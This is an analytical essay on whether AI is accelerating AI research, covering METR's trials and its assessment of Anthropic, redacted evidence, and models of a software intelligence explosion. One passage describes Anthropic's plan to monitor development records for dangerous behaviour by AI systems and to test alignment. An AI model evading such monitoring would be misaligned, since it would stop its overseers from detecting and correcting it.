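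In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho criticise predictions that automated AI research will soon lead to nanotechnology and near-light-speed spacecraft. They argue that these predictions often consider only how capable AI will become and not how hard the technology is to build. AGI is a much smaller step, but people who expect automated research to produce it could answer the same objection by listing the abilities that AI still lacks and estimating what data each one requires.

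Whether automating AI research is enough again depends on the definition of AGI. If AI only has to do 95% of remote work, it can lack a few abilities that take years of experience to learn, and automated research might well supply the rest. If it has to match top experts at virtually everything, AGI won't arrive until AI has the ability that takes longest to develop.

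## How much AI already speeds up AI research

People who say that AI is speeding up AI research may mean that researchers write code faster, that they do their whole job faster, or that a company's models improve faster. The same AI produces very different speedups by these three measures. A researcher who used to spend half her week coding and can now write code five times as fast gets through the same work in 60% of the time, so she is 1.67 times as fast overall. If half of the improvement in her company's models comes from researchers' ideas and half from using more chips, the models will improve at most 1.33 times as fast. The gain will be smaller still if she has to wait for chips to test her ideas.

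Timelines depend on how fast models improve, which is the hardest of these speeds to measure. Most published figures are about coding.

### METR's trials with software developers

The best-controlled evidence comes from two randomised trials by METR. In the first, run in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), but the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach's blog post on the trial.

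METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). With AI, the original developers took 18% less time on tasks (about 1.2 times as fast) and the new developers took 4% less (about 1.04 times as fast). Neither result rules out no effect, because both confidence intervals extend to a 9% increase in task time.

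METR thinks these figures are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours without AI but two hours with it.

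Leaving out a few tasks of this kind can noticeably lower the measured speedup. If a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI saves 4% of the time on nine of them and 90% on the other, she is 1.14 times as fast over all ten. If she keeps the tenth task out of the trial, she will appear to be only 1.04 times as fast.

People stayed away from the study partly because of their enthusiasm for AI and partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The timings are also unreliable for developers who ran several agents at once, because they often worked on something else while they waited.

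In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) looked for larger effects in the same data. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain the most. So the benefit was modest even where developers expected a big one. The tasks they held back from the experiment may have been more extreme, but this result is a reason to doubt that including them would have turned a small speed-up into a huge one.

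These developers did not work at AI companies, and agents have improved a great deal since 2025, so the trials are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic now. They are more useful as a warning about self-reports, because the developers in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping them.

### Reports from Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's employees report much larger effects, and their estimates have risen quickly. In an earlier Anthropic system card (a company's published document on a new model's abilities and risks), quoted by the forum user wunan, heavy users of AI reported a median speed-up of two times and a mean of more than three. For Claude Mythos Preview, in spring 2026, the figure was four times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them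 about 12 times faster.

These are estimates of labour uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines the term strictly. An uplift of four means that Anthropic would be equally happy to keep AI or to lose it and have every technical employee get four hours of work done in each hour, including thinking and meetings. An uplift of 12 would be equivalent to employees doing a year's work in a month. The author considered it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached an uplift of four.

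The self-reports may be too high. The October figure comes from informal Slack polls in which people voted with emoji reactions. Those most excited about AI may be more likely to vote, and voters can see how their colleagues voted. METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had also criticised a more formal staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports for its sample size, its coarse questions and the way it framed them.

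People may also overestimate the speedup by counting work they would have skipped without AI as if they would have done it all by hand. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas. A researcher who now runs ten experiments a week instead of one may say that AI has made her ten times as productive. But without AI she would have chosen the most promising experiment. If the other nine together are worth only as much as that one, her useful output has doubled.

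All of these errors inflate the estimates, but nobody knows by how much. Even if the true uplift were a quarter of what the October poll suggests, AI would make researchers three times as fast.

### Anthropic's records of code

Measuring code output avoids relying on people's estimates of their own speed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each added eight times as much code per day to the company's software as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

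Tom's Hardware reports other figures from Anthropic. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that the company adds to its software. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. This is a large improvement at one kind of engineering, but Anthropic's engineers have presumably already made the real training code much more efficient, so the result doesn't mean that the company can train its models at a fiftieth of the cost.

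Kwa (2026), the lead author of METR's original paper on time horizons, estimates what eight times as much code implies for research output. Assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, he finds that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output in all the standard economic models he used. In one simple model of this type, research output is the square root of the product of the amount of code and the amount of other work. With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output is 2.8 times as high.

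The assumption about quality is the weakest part of the argument. AI-written code can be wordy, and in METR's study, maintainers would have rejected about half of the software fixes that passed the automated tests. If half of Anthropic's extra code is worthless, the useful amount has risen fourfold and the simple model gives a doubling. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

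### METR's assessment of progress at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the most thorough attempt to measure the speed of progress directly. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improve now with how fast they improved before, and then tried to estimate how much of the difference is due to AI.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time people had access to Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it provided free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models but did not get to try them.

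The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, to put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

| METR's analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
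| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, including redacted evidence | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) |

A pace of 1.9 times means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress in one. The interval around this figure is too narrow, because it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to Brinsa, the estimate can range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the difficulty of test tasks is assumed to be distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be hardly any acceleration. METR's conclusion that the pace has roughly doubled therefore depends heavily on its other evidence.

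METR offers two explanations for why the figure falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the recent rise only reflects the correction of that error. This would favour the lower figure. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case adding those companies' models distorts the comparison and the higher figure is favoured.

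All of these estimates concern well-specified tasks, and METR warns that progress on messier work may not have sped up as much (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Many of the benchmarks in AECI are also close to saturation, so it is harder to place the newest models on the scale.

METR had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz points out, so the team's expectations are unlikely to explain the result. Most, but not all, of those who worked on the assessment agreed that the pace had about doubled.

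### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

Anthropic's models began improving faster in late 2025, and METR is confident that this was not because the company's training computation started growing faster. METR thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part at first, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It calls this a very uncertain guess.

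If Anthropic's pace is 1.9 times what it was and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace would have reached about 1.2 times without AI. AI has then raised it by about 60%, from 1.2 to 1.9. With the lower estimate of 1.4, AI has raised it by about 30%, from 1.08 to 1.4. Even the higher figure is much smaller than the speed-ups that employees report, but the estimates and the reports can both be right, because faster researchers are only one cause of better models.

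Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. One researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR thinks AI cannot yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" which suggested that it soon might.

Outsiders cannot easily check the 80% figure. Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version. She finds the public version convincing enough to call it the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years.

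### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of METR's best evidence. The removed material includes important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

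This reason is plausible, since a company that has found a way to train models faster would not want its competitors to learn it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, admitted the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

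METR disclosed other limits on its independence. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Halfway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making its models more capable.

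None of this is evidence that METR's estimate is wrong. But a reader who does not want to rely on METR's judgement has only the public analysis of AECI, which is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

### A jump that looks like a change of pace

A single large model can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a company's score rises by 15 points a year, and halfway through one year the company releases a much larger model that adds 10 points on top of the usual progress. The score rises by 25 points that year, 1.7 times the normal amount, although the company was improving at the same pace before and after the release. Anyone who draws one straight line through the whole year will conclude that progress has sped up and will expect far too large a gain the next year.

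This could have happened at Anthropic, because Mythos Preview was the first of a new family of larger models and scored far above its predecessors. METR answers that newer, unreleased models have kept improving faster than the old trend, which would not have happened if Mythos had been only a one-off jump. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have believed in such a jump, but that the internal models rule it out. In its system card for a Haiku model, Anthropic had estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 times. The estimate rose to 1.9 with the new internal models.

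Progress could still have both jumped and sped up. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and finds that the data fit well if progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. If progress sped up only ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which would give researchers time to benefit from it, the figure is 1.69. On this reading, the jump explains between a quarter and a third of the acceleration that METR measured, and the rest is a real change of pace. But the graph has few models and their scores are uncertain, so it can't show which reading is correct.

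### A late gain from reasoning models

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist proposes instead that Anthropic's recent acceleration may be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI saw a year earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around when reasoning models appeared. Nostalgebraist points out that this was mainly an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models did not start improving faster until late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up once, by a factor of about two.

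OpenAI's models gained about 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the same pace that began in 2024. If AI assistance were the main cause of Anthropic's speedup, OpenAI ought to have sped up a second time, since its researchers also use agents heavily. The steady pace therefore favours nostalgebraist's explanation, although two models are not much evidence, and Anthropic may simply be making better use of AI.

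METR's finding about training computation doesn't clearly refute it either. A company can greatly increase its reinforcement learning from a small base while its total training computation grows at the usual rate. METR could probably have noticed this, because Anthropic gave it separate data on the computation used for each kind of training. METR's view that factors other than AI were important in late 2025 is also compatible with a late gain from reasoning. The disagreement is about why Anthropic is still improving so fast a year later, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons on that question.

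The answer affects forecasts, because a gain from reinforcement learning is likely to run out sooner than one from AI assistance.

### Google DeepMind's reports

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company put that down to more computing power and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

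The report is a useful check on Anthropic's figures for code. AI can write most of a company's code without making that company's models improve noticeably faster, so the 80% share at Anthropic doesn't by itself show that research has sped up.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, seemed to give AI more credit the following month. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that, in an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. Here the term means only that AI helps scientists design, train and debug the next AI.

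The two statements may be compatible. If new ideas are getting harder to find, progress would slow without help from AI, and AI could contribute a lot while only keeping the pace steady. Progress may also have sped up between the October report and the interview. A faster release schedule, which the article also credits to AI, is poor evidence that it did, because a company can release models more often while improving each one by less.

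OpenAI's reports show researchers writing more code and running more experiments, but they contain no estimate of how much faster the models improve, so they do not resolve the disagreement between the companies.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic formally defines a threshold for dangerous acceleration in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks whose current version has been in use since 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one of the two ways to reach the threshold is to have a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic does not think its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is close to this.

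The other way is for progress to double, so that Anthropic makes two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity is not enough. The baseline is the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, which is also the fastest rate it has sustained without such help. Automated research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to speed progress up further if it continues.

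METR's estimate of 1.9 is not directly comparable with this threshold because METR used Anthropic's average pace from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, which may have included a slow stretch. The acceleration could be smaller when measured against the fastest pace Anthropic had previously sustained.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration below a factor of two. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this, partly because its models already scored too well for its tests to measure further improvement. The private version suggested an acceleration closer to two. METR calculated from its figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and Anthropic had written that the true figure could plausibly exceed two, though it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low.

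In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not. After reading METR's later assessment, Cotra thinks Anthropic has now crossed it.

Anthropic's official position changed within days. On 2 November, it wrote in a prospectus for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it published the system card for Mythos 5.2, which it thought had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

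The last two statements are consistent, because the system card concerns a single model and the threshold also covers progress that Anthropic expects. It makes sense to include expected progress, because a research speedup shows up in benchmarks only after it has produced better models, so a company that waits for benchmarks will react late. Anthropic admitted in its prospectus that it had at least once identified a significant acceleration only after the fact.

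Under the policy, Anthropic plans to respond by recording all critical AI development and using AI to search the records for dangerous behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans to test systematically whether its models are aligned, and to write risk reports that outsiders can review. As of 10 November, it was still working out what else meeting the threshold should change. It has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

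## Whether faster AI research would keep accelerating

When AI speeds up AI research, the research produces better AI, which can speed up the research again. Whether this loop accelerates depends on two opposing effects. Better AI adds to the research effort, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If the first effect is stronger even when a company gets no more chips, AI will improve its own software faster and faster. Forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion.

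### What a doubled pace says about researchers

METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. From this rate of model improvement, Cotra infers how much AI must be speeding up the researchers.

Effective compute depends on training computation and algorithms, and researchers work only on the algorithms. Suppose each factor used to supply half of the growth in effective compute. To double that growth while training computation grows at its usual rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast, because they have to supply three halves of the original growth instead of one half. If algorithms used to supply two-thirds of the growth, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

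Better algorithms require experiments as well as labour. Cotra assumes that labour and computation for experiments matter equally, so the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product. If computation for experiments grows as usual, improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Hiring and new chips used to compensate for this, but Anthropic's human workforce still grows at roughly the old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months, AI may have to multiply research labour by about ten to do this, though the figure could be much higher or lower. That is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October.

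Cotra's multiple is a labour uplift, so it refers to how fast people work, not how many there are. Ten people can't usually finish one person's work in a tenth of the time, so she doubts that Anthropic could have sped up this much by hiring, however many people it added.

The range is lower if other causes account for part of the acceleration. METR guesses that AI is responsible for 80% of it, which would put the pace at about 1.2 without AI and 1.9 with it. If training computation contributes 0.5 to each figure, the contribution from algorithms rises from 0.7 to 1.4. AI would then have doubled the rate of algorithmic improvement, which takes four times as much labour even before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find.

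In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to the assumption about experiments, because a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Tadepalli uses a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computation to the power 0.45. In that model, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour if research computation stays on its old path, but only three times as much if the company also doubles research computation relative to that path. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration.

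METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. That may not answer Tadepalli, because companies use most of their research computation for experiments. If a company buys more chips because AI has made its researchers faster, those chips are still an indirect effect of AI, but they can't contribute to an explosion in software alone.

### The condition for continued acceleration

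A simple model shows what the loop needs. Let A be the quality of AI software, Q all the research input so far, L research labour and C experiment computation. Then

A = Q^r

research input per year = L^a × C^(1−a)

The number r is the return to research. Doubling all the research ever done doubles the quality of the software if r is 1 and quadruples it if r is 2. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour compared with computation. Cotra assumes that they matter equally, which makes a one half.

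Now suppose AI does all the research and the company gets no more chips. If the software becomes twice as good, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Each doubling of A then multiplies the speed of research by 2^a. But the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. Progress therefore accelerates only if a is greater than 1/r, which means r × a is greater than 1.

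If a = 1/2 and r = 3, then r × a is 1.5. Each doubling requires 1.26 times as much research as the one before, but the AI workforce does research 1.41 times as fast. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes 5.3 months and the third 4.8. The model reaches infinity after about 55 months. Real software can't do that, so the result only means that progress keeps accelerating until something outside the model stops it.

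With a = 1/2 and r = 1, the product is 0.5. Each doubling requires twice as much research as the one before but makes the workforce only 1.41 times as fast. Successive doublings take 6, 8.5, 12 and 17 months, so software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

The model assumes that AI labour grows exactly as fast as software quality. A technical forum post titled *Appendix* tried to estimate this relationship and found an exact match. It describes the exact match as a coincidence but predicts that the true relationship is close to one for one. Companies might do slightly better by making their AI run faster instead of only making it cheaper.

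Even a loop that fails the condition could produce a lot of progress. Suppose software used to double in quality every 7.5 months, and full automation suddenly multiplies research labour by 100. With a = 1/2, research becomes ten times as fast, so the first doubling takes about three weeks. With r = 1, each later doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and after seven doublings progress has slowed to about its pace before automation. Those seven doublings take 19 months in total, instead of more than four years at the old pace. AGI could therefore arrive soon after automated research without any explosion, if automation increases research labour enough.

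### Estimates of the return to research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Leading companies' staff has grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so the paper assumes that effort triples each year. It also uses an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which makes r equal to 1.

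Several other estimates of algorithmic progress give very different returns. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return to research, r | r × a, if a is one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3 times | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Pretraining, small models only | 1.5 times | 0.4 | 0.2 |
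| Pretraining, largest models only | 2.5 times | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| All stages of development (2025 estimate) | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| All stages of development (2026 estimate) | 10 times | 2.1 | 1.05 |

Only the highest estimate passes the threshold, and it does so narrowly. The relevant estimates are the two that cover all stages, since automated researchers would work on every stage, but one is barely above 1 and the other is above 2. Research effort is also hard to measure. If it had only doubled each year, r in the first row would be 1.6.

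Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic about the loop. They compare the improvement in AI software with growth in the number of researchers and find that the software has probably improved faster. This means an r above 1, so they conclude that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. But they treat scarce computation as a separate obstacle, so their comparison corresponds to the model with a = 1, where an r just above 1 is enough for an explosion. With a = 1/2, r has to exceed 2. If r is between 1 and 2, an explosion depends on how much research relies on chips.

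One way to estimate a is from spending. A company that divides its money sensibly spends more on the input that contributes more, and in this model labour's share of spending should equal a. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. An a of one third would raise the threshold for r to 3, compared with 1.8 for Greenblatt's a of 0.55.

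### The loop with today's AI

The condition above applies when AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether the loop is strong enough now, when AI mostly helps human researchers. If r is 1, research effort has to double each time software efficiency doubles. In their data, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so each point has to add about 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

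Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each extra point of benchmark score actually speeds up work by 9%. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the time it came out Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold speed-up. Spread over 16 points, that is a compounded gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think 9% is probably too high, because the fourfold figure is self-reported and labour is only one input to research.

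The average over that period may hide a rise towards the end. Staff reported a fourfold speed-up in the spring of 2026 and a 12-fold one in October. If Anthropic's models gained seven ECI points in between, which is about half a year's progress for the best models, the reported speed-up grew by 17% per point, roughly the required rate. But if labour has half the weight in research, effort grew by only 8% per point. Whether growth reached the required rate therefore depends on labour's weight, and both estimates rely on informal polls.

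The figure could also jump as AI takes over the last human tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between better AI doing its present research tasks more efficiently and doing tasks that previously required people. In its model, tasks are complements, so a lot of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another. If people still have to do a fifth of the work, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole process only five times as fast. When that share falls to a tenth, the limit rises to ten times. A feedback loop that looks weak when people do a fifth of the work may therefore become much stronger just before they stop being needed. By design, the model leaves out limits on computation for training and experiments.

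### Whether labour can replace chips

All these calculations use a formula in which more labour can always make up for a lack of chips, though with diminishing effect. But researchers with many ideas and very few chips might soon stop making progress. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1 gives the formula used so far. Above 1, labour and chips are substitutes. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input eventually limits the result.

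The table shows how much faster research becomes when labour grows and computation does not, if the two start with equal weight.

| Labour multiplied by | Elasticity 0.7 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 100 | 3.7 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| 1,000 | 4.5 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| Any amount | at most 5 times | no limit | no limit |

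*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, quotes Epoch AI's objection that if labour and computation are complements, a software-driven acceleration can last only until computation runs short. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution between the two in AI research, but noted that complements are common elsewhere in the economy. One study put the elasticity between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7. With that value, research can never become more than five times as fast on the same chips, so an intelligence explosion would die out however high the return to research.

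Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computation for AI itself. They fitted two statistical models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first, labour and computation were substitutes. The second adjusted for the size of the leading AI models, on the assumption that useful experiments have to grow with them, and found that labour and computation were complements. Data on four companies over ten years can't show which statistical model is right, so the estimate depends on a prior view about how large experiments have to be.

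The comparison with factories also has a weakness. Starting from equal weights and an elasticity of 0.7, the formula also implies that extra chips could never have made a fixed group of researchers more than five times as productive. Few people would accept that limit for the researchers of 2012, who had only a tiny fraction of today's computing power. When one input becomes plentiful, researchers change how they work, so an elasticity that is accurate for small changes may be badly wrong for thousandfold changes.

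Anthropic's acceleration provides a little evidence about the bottleneck objection. Davidson argues that if extra labour has already doubled the pace without a shortage of computation, the strongest versions of the objection are wrong. By Cotra's arithmetic, if AI alone doubled the pace, algorithms must be improving at least 2.5 times as fast. With equal weights on labour and computation, that is impossible for any elasticity below about 0.57. The factory value of 0.7 is still possible, but it would require AI to have multiplied research labour by 12 to 26, instead of Cotra's four to nine. Davidson still considers shortages plausible and thinks they were always more likely to appear later. The inference is also weaker if Tadepalli is right that Anthropic's researchers got more chips.

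Experiments could settle much of this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computation for experiments, then compare how much progress they make. Using AI agents as the labour would cost less than using people. An even cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips or both.

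### Waiting for training runs

Training a leading model from scratch takes months, and no number of automated researchers can learn how well the finished model works before the run ends. In the accelerating example above, the seventh doubling takes three months. Soon afterwards, software quality would in theory double before a single three-month run finished.

Long training runs slow this acceleration, but a company can use part of each improvement to shorten the next run. If better algorithms make training nine times as efficient, a run that used to take 90 days can take 30 and still have three times as much effective compute as before. The company gives up some quality for speed, so acceleration is slower than it would be if training were instant. Developers can also improve a finished model by giving it more reinforcement learning or better tools, without repeating the longest stage of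 training. Eth and Davidson consider training time a real obstacle but think these workarounds could still allow progress to keep accelerating.

### The size of experiments

Many AI researchers see experiments as a more serious limit. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked researchers to imagine that AI had made research labour abundant and to estimate how much sooner ten years of normal progress would arrive. Most named how long experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said that their experiments already had to wait for chips, so more labour would not produce an enormous speed-up.

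Companies can't free many chips for experiments by training fewer final models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computation in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Moving all of that 10% to experiments would give them only 11% more computation.

The usual reply is that better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. If software becomes twice as efficient, researchers can train a test model of the same quality with half the computation, so they can run twice as many tests on the same chips. The number of experiments then grows along with AI labour. If labour and experiments both grow in proportion to A, it no longer matters how well one can replace the other, and the threshold falls from r × a > 1 to r > 1.

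Better algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips only if small experiments remain informative. If researchers have to test each new idea on the largest model their chips can train, better algorithms improve the test models but do not increase the number of tests. Better research taste would save computation in either case.

Some algorithms also become useful only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and others, who found faster progress in pretraining for the largest models than for small ones. They describe an extreme case with the formula

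capability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training computation. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 then does nothing until the company gets more chips. If AI algorithms are anything like this, automated researchers could find brilliant methods that nobody has the hardware to use.

Researchers may have found so many methods of this kind only because companies kept buying chips. If everyone expects next year's models to use several times as much computation, researchers have little reason to look for methods that work best at today's scale. Automated researchers with a fixed number of chips would look for those methods. Nobody knows how many they would find, because leading companies have not had to search without adding chips.

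### Harder ideas and temporary spurts

Estimates of r, the return to research, already account for ideas getting harder to find, because researchers were using up easy ideas throughout the years the estimates are based on. A sceptic therefore can't count this difficulty a second time, though r itself may fall.

The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research could stall because some improvements have a ceiling. If a piece of chip software already uses half of the chip's capacity, improving it can at most double its speed. The loop could also stall because AI may be good at improving only some parts of the system. Suppose training has two components, each responsible for half the cost, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. The total cost falls from 100 to 55, so training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that component became free, training would be only twice as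 efficient. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "growth spurt" for a period in which the loop seems to sustain itself and then stalls.

They expect AI to help most where checking an improvement takes few resources, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. AI's current successes on research tasks that are scored fit this pattern, which is a reason to be careful about extrapolating from them.

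A spurt of progress can continue if AI also learns to improve the other component, and some limits are very far away. The computation required to train a model as good as GPT-2 has fallen by a factor of about 700 since 2019. But people achieved this while research effort grew enormously, so it doesn't show that another 700-fold reduction is possible with the same chips.

Data may be a harder limit than ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text used for pretraining. They think filtering probably gives a one-time gain, but that AI could produce more data for later stages of training, including practice problems for reinforcement learning. AI can produce such problems most easily in mathematics and programming.

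### METR on bottlenecks at Anthropic

METR looked for such limits at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that it observed no strong diminishing returns. These findings are some evidence that acceleration could continue, because the METR team saw internal forecasts and talked to the people whose experiments a bottleneck would have delayed.

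But readers can't see the reasons, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Bot Mutiny notes that the public version also lacks separate figures for each stage of model training. Those figures might have shown whether the faster progress came from a few components, as in a growth spurt, or from all of them.

The finding covers only about a year, during which Anthropic was still getting more chips. METR could be right that nothing will soon stop the acceleration even if r × a is below 1, because a loop that needs a growing supply of chips can keep speeding up as long as the supply grows fast enough.

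Davidson divides the loop into three stages and asks what METR's report implies for each. In the first, more capable AI provides more research labour, and he now thinks this effect is much stronger than he used to think. In the second, more labour increases total research effort, though a shortage of computation could still limit this increase. He has changed his mind only slightly about this stage. In the third, more effort produces better AI, and he has become a little more optimistic about the returns. He argues that people who doubt that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration should raise their estimate for this third stage, because something else must then have made progress easier. In a later version of the essay, he still describes his overall update as strong towards early automation of research, but only moderate towards an intelligence explosion.

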